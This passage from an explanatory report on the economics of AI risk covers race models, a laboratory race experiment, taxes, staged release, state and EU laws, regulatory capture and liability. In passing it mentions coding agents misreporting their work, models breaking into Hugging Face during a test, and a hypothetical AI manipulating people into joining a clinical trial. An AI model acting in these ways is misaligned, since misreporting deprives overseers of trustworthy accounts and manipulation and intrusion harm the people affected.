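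They also find a critical market size above which companies race even though winning has a negative expected value. Suppose success is worth 100 to the winner, every company would lose 50 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 70%. The expected value of winning is then 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50 = −5. Every company would prefer that nobody built the system. But if a rival will build it anyway, a company that stays out still expects to lose 35, so it does better by trying to win. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the economists work, suggests that this explains why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology.

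Giving each developer more resources always speeds up the race. Whether it also makes the outcome more dangerous depends on how the market's size compares with the critical size. In markets below the critical size, developers may use the extra resources for safety as well as speed, so a limit on computing power could make the outcome more dangerous.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are also more hopeful than Gan about restraint. In their model, if one company can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors slow down too. In Gan's main case, rivals hardly respond to a small slowdown and only partly follow a large one. Their response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of the business, and nobody has measured that relative size.

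### When rivals can watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and never reacts to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety, which could mean the state of alignment research, advances at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the leading company's capability is at or below the level of safety. Above that level, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits.

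A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. Suppose α is 2, β is 1, and safety advances half as fast as capability does when a company races at full speed. If both companies slow to the pace of safety, each gives up 0.5 in profit growth (half of 2 − 1). A company that slows down alone gives up 1 (half of 2), because its rival's growth still reduces its profit at the full rate.

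Three outcomes are possible, depending on the hazard of racing:

- below 0.5, the growth is worth the danger, and the companies cannot keep to the slower pace;
- between 0.5 and 1, they may both race or both go slowly, depending on what each expects of the other;
- above 1, a company gains by slowing for a while even if its rival does not, so endless racing is no longer stable.

In the middle range, both companies can hold back without a contract, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too. But if safety is already far behind, the leader prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

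The threat also works only if companies notice when a rival speeds up. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may see the progress only months later. Suppose a company races in secret for a year while safety advances at half speed. By the time its rival can respond, the company has a lead equal to six months of full-speed work. In the middle range, companies stop holding back if this lag is long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that developers could shorten the lag by letting outside evaluators follow their internal progress.

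*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models companies that can stop developing but never start again. When the danger is high enough, each company wants to stop if and only if its rival does. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described such a position in January 2026. When an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

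Neither company goes past a certain point if each sees immediately when the other stops, but both may keep going until there is a disaster if they find out slowly. Each may also suspect that its rival will never stop, and if the suspicion is strong enough, disaster is certain. Faster detection does not always help, because it means a company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, each team chooses only once, after learning its rivals' capabilities, so it can use the information only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a company can respond to what it sees a rival do. Information is therefore more likely to help if it comes quickly and companies can still change their behaviour.

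### An experiment with 338 players

Most evidence about AI races comes from models like these. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they play such a model as a game. The study recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 players.

The players competed in pairs, with each player representing a company. In every round they chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings. The maximum risk of a setback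 was 10%, 60% or 90%, and a winner's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

Games lasted nine rounds on average. The table shows what each player could expect if both always made the same choice, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected winnings if both always choose Safe | Expected winnings if both always choose Unsafe | Actual share of Unsafe choices |
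|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

People chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when both players would have done far better by playing Safe. Unsafe was tempting because, at the highest risk, a player who chose it just once in nine rounds against a rival who never did would win the whole prize with only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99.

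Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Play at 60% and 90% differed by less than 0.03 standard deviations. They added the 10% version later, and play in it differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation.

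The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen Unsafe in the previous round. Part of this may be because some pairs play more aggressively throughout. The regression planned in advance allows for such differences between pairs. In that regression, for players who had just chosen Safe, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe choice, and the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

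The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and this result was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler analysis of all rounds, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often.

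The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because every player had a rival and the prize never changed. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several earlier tournament experiments that come closer to showing this. In those experiments, people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the reward.

A laboratory game can show whether people respond to incentives as a theory predicts, but not how strong the incentives are for a company with investors, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. In this game, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the results are weak evidence about a disaster that would harm everyone. A better test would make both players lose when either caused a disaster, and compare pairs who compete for a prize with pairs who don't.

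### Why competition increases some kinds of safety and reduces others

In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads the companies that use a language model to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's profit, whereas in the race models it leads developers to take more risk. These results are compatible because the models describe different kinds of failure.

Competition rewards a company for taking business from its rivals. A safer product attracts customers when failures hurt them and they can tell which product fails less often. But if the failure is a disaster that would hit everyone, buying from the more careful developer doesn't protect a customer, and a developer that delays to be careful loses business to faster rivals. In the next example, with amounts in millions of dollars, one developer considers two precautions that cost $10 million each.

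| Precaution | Cost | Gain to the developer apart from competition | Business won from rivals or lost to them | Decision without rivals | Decision with rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop agents from deleting customers' files | 10 | 6 | +8 | Leave it out | Do it |
| Spend another month testing for loss of control | 10 | 12 | −8 | Do it | Leave it out |

A developer without rivals gains little from protecting the files, because few customers would give up AI over the problem. Competition gives the developer more reason to protect them, because customers can switch. But the extra month of testing stops being worthwhile once customers can buy a newer model elsewhere.

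Even when buyers can tell which agent is safer, they may prefer a faster or more capable one, and a developer rushing to release its product may leave faults for customers to find. Competition is also likely to weaken safeguards against misuse, because they attract few customers. Where the same safety work protects both customers and the public, competition can reduce the danger to the public too, but developers still lose business through delays that customers don't value.

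Neither kind of model shows the total effect of competition, because each leaves out an effect that the other includes. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and in Gan's model developers earn nothing from serving customers. A merger between two developers could therefore lower the risk of a shared disaster while giving customers fewer alternatives when an agent misbehaves.

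## Correcting prices or setting rules: taxes, standards and staged release

A government that thinks developers take too much risk can put a price on that risk with a tax, or it can set rules through a standard, a ban or a required test. If the tax or rule applies to every developer at once, a careful developer is at less of a disadvantage to its rivals.

A Pigouvian tax on AI would ideally fall on the risk itself. The developer in the earlier example refused to pay $5 billion to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, because the cut was worth only $1 billion to the developer, though it was worth $100 billion to society. If the government taxed the developer $99 billion for each 0.1 percentage points of risk, the cut would be worth the full $100 billion to the developer, which would then pay for it.

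A tax can also cost less than a standard, because it leaves the safety work to whoever can do it cheaply. Suppose developer A can remove a source of harm for 2, developer B can remove a similar one for 10, and each source causes 5 in damage. Under a tax of 5, A removes its source and B pays the tax, so society bears 2 in safety costs and 5 in damage, a total of 7. A standard that required both to remove their sources would cost 12, more than the 10 in damage they would cause with no regulation.

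Nobody can directly measure the risk that a model creates, so the government has to tax something it can observe and hope that this proxy rises and falls with the harm.

### What a government could tax

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) compares several candidates for the tax base, the quantity that the government taxes.

| Tax base | What it tracks | What it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
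| Computing power | The scale of training and use | Charges safety tests at the same rate as work on capability |
| Use of AI services | How much customers rely on AI | Misses most training, and models that companies run in-house |
| Electricity and water | The burden on local supplies | Ignores what the model can do |
| Revenue or profit | Who gains from AI | Takes the same share from careful and careless developers |
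| Measured misalignment | Behaviour in a test | Rewards developers for training to the test |
| Realised harm | The damage itself | Comes too late, and depends on tracing the harm to a developer |

Developers could avoid some of these taxes without becoming safer. If the government taxed purchases of computing power, large developers could build their own data centres, unless the tax also covered internal use. If it taxed only models above a certain size, developers could restructure to stay below the threshold. Any tax that applies in only one place also encourages companies to move their computing elsewhere. In Pinter's model, a charge on AI capacity in the wrong industry makes agents in another industry misbehave more.

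A tax on profit is harder to escape but gives developers no reason to be careful. Suppose a developer earns 90 if it tests a model thoroughly and 100 if it doesn't. A 30% tax leaves it with 63 or 70, so it still earns more by skipping the test. Faivre and Cen therefore see taxes on unusually high profits mainly as a way to raise money from the companies that gain most.

They also consider lower taxes for companies whose systems do well on safety benchmarks. This comes closest to taxing misalignment directly. For example, a charge of $1 million for each percentage point in Gray Swan's cheating test would cost OpenAI $0.8 million for GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind $62.8 million for Gemini 3.8 Flash. However, a low score in that test is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone make a weapon. Tying money to the score would also give developers more reason to make their models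 behave well in the test than in general. Faivre and Cen warn that governments would have to keep updating such benchmarks and watch for gaming.

The harms that are easiest to tax are not always externalities that justify a tax. Faivre and Cen's leading example is the higher electricity bills of people who live near data centres. If bills rise only because data centres bid up the price of power, the increase is a pecuniary externality, which is not in itself a reason for a tax. The case for a tax is stronger where a utility builds capacity for data centres that goes unused and, with its regulator's approval, spreads the cost over everyone's bills.

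Some harms may be unsuitable for any tax. A company that pays for each privacy violation may come to treat the payment as permission, and Faivre and Cen doubt that a government should sell such permission. For irreversible harms, they favour acting early in the production chain, before a dangerous model is widely available.

A tax too low to change anyone's behaviour can still pay for inspectors. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models, was due to receive at most $10 million in the 2026 budget. A tax bill can also pass the US Senate with a simple majority, whereas other bills often need 60 of the 100 votes.

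### Why slow adoption can be best

If the government cannot price the risk accurately, it could slow the technology down until people understand it better. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (working paper 2023, journal article 2024), Acemoglu and Lensman ask how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be disastrous.

In their model, each industry chooses between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. A disaster may lie ahead, after which the new technology does more damage than it is worth. Some industries that already use it will then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. An industry should adopt the new technology when

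extra output this year > µ × λ × η × (total loss from being stuck)

where µ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back.

In their illustration, µ starts at 20%, λ is 5% and η is 50%. The old technology grows by 2% a year, people discount the future at 4% a year, and the damage after a disaster ranges from one to five times an industry's output. The next table applies their formula to these numbers.

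| Years without a disaster | Chance that one still lies ahead | Industries that should have adopted, if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year | The same, if it grows by 3.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | None | None |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

Adoption is complete after a little over 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. The wait is longer for the faster one because damage in the model grows along with the technology's capabilities, which makes a faster-growing technology more dangerous if it proves hard to abandon. Waiting also gives up relatively little, because most of the benefits of rapid growth lie far in the future and will still be available after a delay.

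Acemoglu and Lensman chose these numbers as an example, and the wait would be much shorter if the initial risk were smaller or adoption were easier to reverse. Their finding that companies adopt too early because they would bear only part of the damage depends less on the numbers.

Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a single tax on all industries usually cannot correct this. Suppose the chance that a disaster lies ahead has fallen to 10% and the new technology grows by 2.6% a year. In social media, a disaster would cause damage each year equal to 5 times the industry's output, and the companies would bear 20% of it. In accounting, the damage would be 2 times output, and the companies would bear 95% of it. Their formula puts the right tax at 71% of output in social media and about 2% in accounting.

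Any single tax rate is badly wrong for social media companies, accountants or both. Whatever the rate, social media companies will adopt the technology before accountants because they bear less of the damage. Society would want them to adopt it later. A single tax can work only if the industries that would harm society most are also the ones that would harm themselves most.

Where that is not the case, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the most dangerous industries from using the technology until a set date and letting the others choose when to adopt it. They prove that some rule of this kind is better than none. The rule can also be combined with a general tax, which delays adoption in every industry.

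### Learning by waiting or by using

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people discover some harms only by using the technology, which can be a reason to adopt it faster.

Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, also causes damage of 4 in each. If people can't learn whether it is harmful, they should adopt it only when the chance of harm is below 25%. Now suppose using it everywhere for one period reveals whether it is harmful. With a 35% chance of harm, the expected net benefit in the first period is 1 − 0.35 × 4 = −0.4. People continue in the second period only if AI proved harmless, so that period's expected value is 0.65 × 1 = 0.65. The total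 is 0.25, so they should adopt AI at once even though they expect a net loss in the first period.

This depends on being able to stop using whatever people adopt in the first period. If that isn't possible, the best choice can be quite different.

| Chance that AI is harmful | Best first step if people can go back | Best first step if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Adopt everywhere | Adopt in two thirds of uses |
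| 35% | Adopt everywhere | Do not adopt |

In the top right cell, partial adoption has a two-thirds chance of revealing any harm while keeping a third of uses out of danger.

Gans's reply is convincing for harms that are frequent, visible and reversible. Only real use showed how often coding agents misreport their work, and a laboratory test would probably miss how students change their habits once everyone has a chatbot. The reply is much weaker for the worst harms. A developer cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, and we might learn that a model can help engineer a plague only after someone has used it to cause one.

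Testing before release is an intermediate option, but it also carries risk, as when models broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### When developers are more optimistic than the regulator

Learning would matter less if developers and regulators agreed about the danger from the start. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows what goes wrong with a tax when the two groups disagree.

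Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer 100, which is also its value to customers, but might cause harm of 20,000. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 1%, while the developer puts it at 0.1%. The government announces a tax equal to the full cost of any harm that occurs.

| | Chance of harm | Expected harm, or expected tax | Expected result of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.1% | 20 | +80 |
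| Regulator, for society | 1% | 200 | −100 |

The developer expects to pay 20 in tax and releases the system, although society expects 200 of harm and 100 of benefit. If both had put the probability of harm at 1%, the developer would have expected to pay 200 and would not have released the system. A tax on realised harm therefore makes developers count the harm to others, but weighted by their own estimate of its probability.

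The government could multiply the tax by ten, so that this developer expects to pay 200, but that would overcharge developers who see the risk accurately. Suppose another system would also earn 100, and everyone agrees that its chance of causing the same harm is 0.2%. The expected harm is only 40, so the system should be released, but its developer would expect to pay 400 and would not release it. The regulator would have to know what each developer privately believes to choose the right multiple for each one. Guerreiro and colleagues add that a company cannot pay more than it has, which weakens any tax on large harms even when everyone agrees about the odds.

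An upfront charge avoids this difficulty if the only choice is whether to release. The regulator charges 200 at the start, based on its own estimate. The developer would gain only 100 from release, so it holds the system back no matter how safe it thinks the system is.

The charge is less reliable when the developer can test the system on a limited number of users. A test exposes people to some harm, but it may show whether a full release would be safe. A developer who expects a good result will overvalue the test and run it on too many people.

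In this example, a system would earn 100 in a full release and do 400 of harm if it is faulty. The regulator puts the chance of a fault at 50%, so the expected harm is again 200. The developer puts the chance at 10%. Testing on a share s of the population has a probability √s of revealing whether the system is faulty. The government charges the developer for the harm the regulator expects, in proportion to the number of users, and drops the charge if the test shows the system is safe.

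- Society loses 100s on the test, and gains 100 afterwards if the test works and the system proves safe. It wants to maximise 0.5 × 100 × √s − 100s, so the best share is about 6%.
- The developer also loses 100s on the test after paying the charge. But it thinks the system is 90% likely to be safe, so it maximises 0.9 × 100 × √s − 100s and tests on about 20%.

At the regulator's odds, the test is worth 6.25 to society at the right size and only 2.25 at the size the developer chooses. Raising the charge during the test from 200 to 280 would get this developer to cut its test to 6%. But at that charge, a developer who agreed with the regulator would test on only 2%. If the government charged developers more for reporting optimistic beliefs, they would all report pessimistic ones.

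The size of the problem depends on how much the two sides disagree about the test's likely result. In the earlier case, where the chances of harm were 0.1% and 1%, both sides would expect the system to pass. The developer would test on 25.0% of the population and society would prefer 24.5%, so the upfront charge would do almost no damage. The charge falls seriously short for novel systems that the regulator thinks could well fail, but much less so for systems that are very probably safe but carry a small risk of catastrophe.

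### A rule in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule instead. In the first stage, the regulator either permits a full release or limits the system to a test of a certain size. In the second stage, it uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or order a withdrawal. In the last example, it would cap the test at 6% of the population. An optimistic developer would want a larger test but could not run one, while a pessimistic developer would be content to stop there. The regulator needs the test results and its own estimate of the danger, but it does not need to know what the developer thinks.

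Developers sometimes stage releases voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model at first, to learn about the risks. They had earlier met scepticism that any company would hold back a product for this reason. In their model, developers run such tests when they expect to suffer from the harm themselves, but they choose tests that are too large and release systems that a planner would withdraw.

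The rule works perfectly in the model partly because the model assumes that there is a single developer, who is never more pessimistic than the regulator, and that everyone sees the test results. A real developer may know more about the results than it reports, or its system may behave better during a test than afterwards. Guerreiro and colleagues also judge every outcome by the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right about the odds, the rule blocks systems that should have gone ahead.

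A tax can also be designed to work like a rule. The taxes that fail charge the same amount for every user. Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax could match their rule if it confiscated the developer's revenue whenever the number of users differed from the number the regulator wanted.

Taxes and liability work much better when developers and regulators initially agree on how great the danger is. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, studies two competing technologies, either of which may prove harmful. He finds that holding developers liable for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. A ban on a technology also stops research that might have improved it until its benefits outweighed its harms.

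### Prices and quantities

Economists have compared taxes with limits since Martin Weitzman's 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. A regulator who knew everything could reach the same outcome with either. But a regulator who doesn't know what safety costs must choose between a tax, which fixes what developers pay for each unit of risk but leaves the amount of risk uncertain, and a limit, which fixes the amount of risk but leaves the cost of meeting it uncertain.

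Suppose a regulator underestimates the cost of removing risk and sets its tax on each unit too low by 1. If each further unit of risk costs 0.1 more to remove than the one before, developers will remove 10 fewer units than the regulator intended. If each costs 10 more, they will remove only 0.1 fewer. A limit on risk is therefore better when costs rise slowly, because small errors in the tax cause large errors in safety. It is also better when a little extra risk could do much more damage. A tax is better when costs rise steeply and damage builds up evenly, because an overly strict limit could then be ruinously expensive.

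This favours limits for a system that becomes catastrophic beyond some level of capability, and taxes for harms that grow gradually with use, such as pollution from data centres. Guerreiro and colleagues also favour limits, but they assume that the regulator does not know how likely the company thinks a disaster is, whereas Weitzman's regulator does not know what safety costs the company.

### What the current laws do

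Lawmakers in the United States have so far mostly required developers to disclose information. California's SB 53 makes large frontier developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), the state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or not following its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires safety plans and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

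Both states impose their full requirements on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act applies more widely and has much larger fines, according to an August 2026 report by The Next Web. The table compares the maximum fines with annual revenues of $500 million, the states' threshold, and $50 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
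|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| New York's RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 3% or slightly more | 3% |

SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about every ten minutes. If keeping to its published framework meant a delay that cost $50 million, the fine alone would not persuade the company to wait. The fine also does not grow with the harm. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is a thousand times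 the maximum fine.

These fines are therefore not Pigouvian taxes, and judging them only as taxes would be a mistake. They punish developers for failing to disclose required information or for making false statements, and the information disclosed can help customers, courts and future regulators. Developers also risk their reputations and may have to pay damages under other laws. But SB 53 leaves developers considerable control over the standard they must meet, because a developer that promises less in its framework has fewer commitments to keep.

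An earlier proposal, California's SB 1047, had stronger financial incentives, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, its fines could have reached 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing power, those limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. The bill would also have required annual independent audits.

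New York will charge large developers fees to pay for their own oversight, which is one of Faivre and Cen's ideas. The final version of the state's RAISE Act left out independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois went further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits make it harder for a developer to break its promises unnoticed, though they don't put a price on risk.

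The EU relies more on limits. Guerreiro and colleagues note that it bans some uses and provides for supervised testing of others before full release, which resembles the first stage of their rule. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. By contrast, neither California nor New York requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model.

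### Governments fail too

All of these remedies depend on governments, which have information problems and incentives of their own, so a government would not necessarily do better than a failing market.

One danger is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them. Suppose a rule would cost five developers $100 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the developers would lose $500 million. But each developer will spend a great deal to stop the rule, while hardly anyone will make an effort to defend a $10 benefit. Political effort on the public's behalf is itself a public good, so people free ride on it. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to use this advantage to win exemptions and narrow definitions, and they cite evidence that companies that lobby more pay lower effective tax rates.

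Capture can also make rules too strict. A large developer may welcome heavy regulation because it can afford a compliance department that would bankrupt a small rival. Dario Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture".

The history of the state laws fits the first kind of capture better than the second. California cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was in the legislature, according to a legislative committee analysis. New York cut its fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both states also spare smaller companies the heaviest duties, which large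 developers would not want if they were using the laws to shut out competitors.

That doesn't prove that lobbying caused the cuts. New York's legislators also wanted to match California, and a lower fine might have been needed to pass any law. Exempting smaller companies is also risky, because the most careless developer may fall below the threshold, and that developer matters most when safety depends on the weakest link.

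Officials also have incentives to be too cautious or not cautious enough. An official who approves a system that causes a disaster may lose her job, but nobody blames her if her caution delays a medical treatment by five years. This encourages too much caution when people are worried about the danger. When the danger seems remote, politicians may care more about the investment and jobs that AI brings before the next election than about safety.

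Regulators may also know less than developers, and governments struggle to match what the industry pays its experts. But a regulator that is unsure of the risk can still have good reason to block a release. In the case where release earns 100 and harm would cost 20,000, suppose the regulator puts the chance of harm at 1%, the developer puts it at 0.1%, and the regulator doesn't know which estimate is right. Allowing the release loses 100 on average if the regulator's estimate is right and gains 80 if the developer's is. If nothing more can be learned, the regulator should block the release whenever its own estimate has more than a 44% chance of being right. A test can be better still, because it gives both sides new evidence.

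Governments can reduce some of these problems through design. Fees from developers can pay for expert staff without an annual budget fight, though an agency funded by the industry may become reluctant to upset it. Independent auditors can carry out checks that officials cannot. Faivre and Cen argue for using tax authorities partly because they already have the staff and legal powers to inspect companies' accounts.

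Coase advised comparing the alternatives that are actually available. Suppose developers want to release 100 systems, each worth 100, and two would do 6,000 of harm each. The table compares some possible decision-makers.

| Who decides | Harmful systems blocked | Harmless systems blocked | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0 of 2 | 0 of 98 | −2,000 |
| A perfect regulator | 2 of 2 | 0 of 98 | +9,800 |
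| A fallible regulator | 1 of 2 | 18 of 98 | +2,100 |
| A captured regulator | 0 of 2 | 18 of 98 | −3,800 |

The fallible regulator misses half of the harmful systems and blocks many harmless ones, but society is still 4,100 better off than if developers decided alone. The captured regulator leaves society worse off than if developers decided alone, because it blocks just as many harmless systems, perhaps to protect its industry allies from competition, and stops none of the harmful ones.

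## Making developers pay for damage: liability and insurance

Taxes and rules require the government to estimate how dangerous a system is before it does any harm. A court can measure the damage afterwards and order the developer to pay for it. A developer that expects this will look for precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent, and the government doesn't need to know what they are. But the developer will still rely on its own estimate of the danger, so it will take too little care if that estimate is too low, as it would under a tax on the harm that occurs.

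Under strict liability, a developer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. In principle, the law requires any precaution that costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a developer could sell an agent in four markets worth 20, 12, 6 and 4. In each market, the agent would cause an expected harm of 10 to outsiders, or 4 if the developer spends 3 on monitoring.

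| Rule | Does the developer monitor the agent? | Its cost per market, including damages | Markets it enters | Net value to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | No | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Negligence | Yes | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| Strict liability | Yes | 7 | 2 | 18 |

Both liability rules make the developer monitor its agent. Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for the remaining harm, so it enters all four markets. Under strict liability, it pays for that harm and stays out of the last two markets, where monitoring and the remaining harm together cost 7, more than the agent is worth. Releasing a system too widely is a form of excessive activity, which a court will miss if it asks only whether the developer was careful.

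A negligence rule also brings back the information problem, because a court has to decide which precautions the developer should have taken. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, courts mostly compare a company with the rest of its industry. If every developer skips the same test, a court may not find any of them negligent for skipping it.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a state law that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. It compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, and argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only the company has access to the evidence about design, training and safety choices.

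Strict liability can also raise prices for the people it protects, because a company that pays for every injury is in effect selling its customers insurance and will charge them for it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that customers may be worse off if their insurance costs rise by more than the added safety is worth. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, asks who can reduce the remaining risk and who can insure it. He would not apply strict liability to AI financial advice, because a falling market hurts all the clients at once and nobody can insure against that. A global AI catastrophe would raise the same problem.

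From December 2026, a new EU product-liability directive will make it easier to claim compensation for harm from defective AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Zurich's *AI poses new challenge for product liability* adds that the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability, so consumers will rely mainly on this directive. Liability under the directive is strict, meaning consumers need not prove negligence, but the product must still have been defective.

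### When the damage exceeds the developer's assets

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses people and companies that are judgment-proof, meaning that their assets are too small to pay what a court orders for the damage they cause. Because they can lose no more than they have, they ignore the rest of the damage when they decide how careful to be.

The table covers a developer that has $500 billion in assets and faces strict liability. Its last two columns give the value of a precaution that lowers the chance of the harm by 0.1 percentage points.

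| Harm | Most the developer can pay | Share of the harm it counts | Value of the precaution to society | Value to the developer, from lower liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $50 billion | All | $50 million | $50 million |
| $5 trillion | $500 billion | One tenth | $5 billion | $500 million |
| Human extinction | Nothing | None | Far more than $5 billion | Nothing |

After human extinction, there would be no court to hear a claim, no one to bring it and nothing to collect. The developer's owners may still fear for their own lives, but liability does not add to that fear.

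The developer also has no reason to limit the damage from a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $5 trillion disaster, and a backup system would reduce the damage to $1 trillion. The backup is worth $40 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would lose its $500 billion in either case.

In unusual cases, a judgment-proof company can take too much care. If it goes bankrupt, the money it spent on precautions would have gone to its victims anyway, so a dollar of precaution costs its owners less than a dollar on average. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* finds that this can lead to excessive care only when a precaution makes an accident less likely, not when it only makes the accident less severe. The effect is tiny for rare catastrophes, since at a 1% chance of disaster, each dollar of precaution costs the owners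 99 cents on average.

Negligence can sometimes work better than strict liability. Suppose a $700 million precaution would halve the chance of the $5 trillion harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer an expected $500 million, so the developer leaves it out. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the disaster happens. The precaution then saves an expected $1 billion, so the developer pays for it. This works only if the court knows the precaution exists and requires it. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that which rule produces more care depends on whether care requires spending money or only effort.

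In 2025, Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurer and wrote the paper on regulation by insurance, concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion bill, that many start-ups could not, and that OpenAI's position was unclear. He thinks the race for market share is a more serious problem for the large companies than being judgment-proof. But he chose $20 billion because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, and a $5 trillion disaster would be 250 times as large.

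Companies can also make themselves judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they owe. The economists Che and Spier give the example of New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s and many victims could not collect the damages courts had awarded them. An AI developer could similarly put a risky product into a subsidiary that owns very little. The Future of Life Institute says frontier developers already use contracts to pass liability to smaller companies that build on their models. In Tsoy's model, moving liability from a provider to its clients changes only the fees, provided the clients can pay damages. If a client with $10 million takes on liability for a possible $1 billion harm, neither company has a financial reason to consider 99% of the harm.

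### Charging more for smaller accidents

If courts cannot make a developer pay for a catastrophe, they could make it pay more for accidents that come close to one. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed doing this through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, published in Noema, proposes that when a company's system causes a harm the company can pay for, but could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe, the company should also pay for the risk of that catastrophe. The essay's example is an AI that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough honestly.

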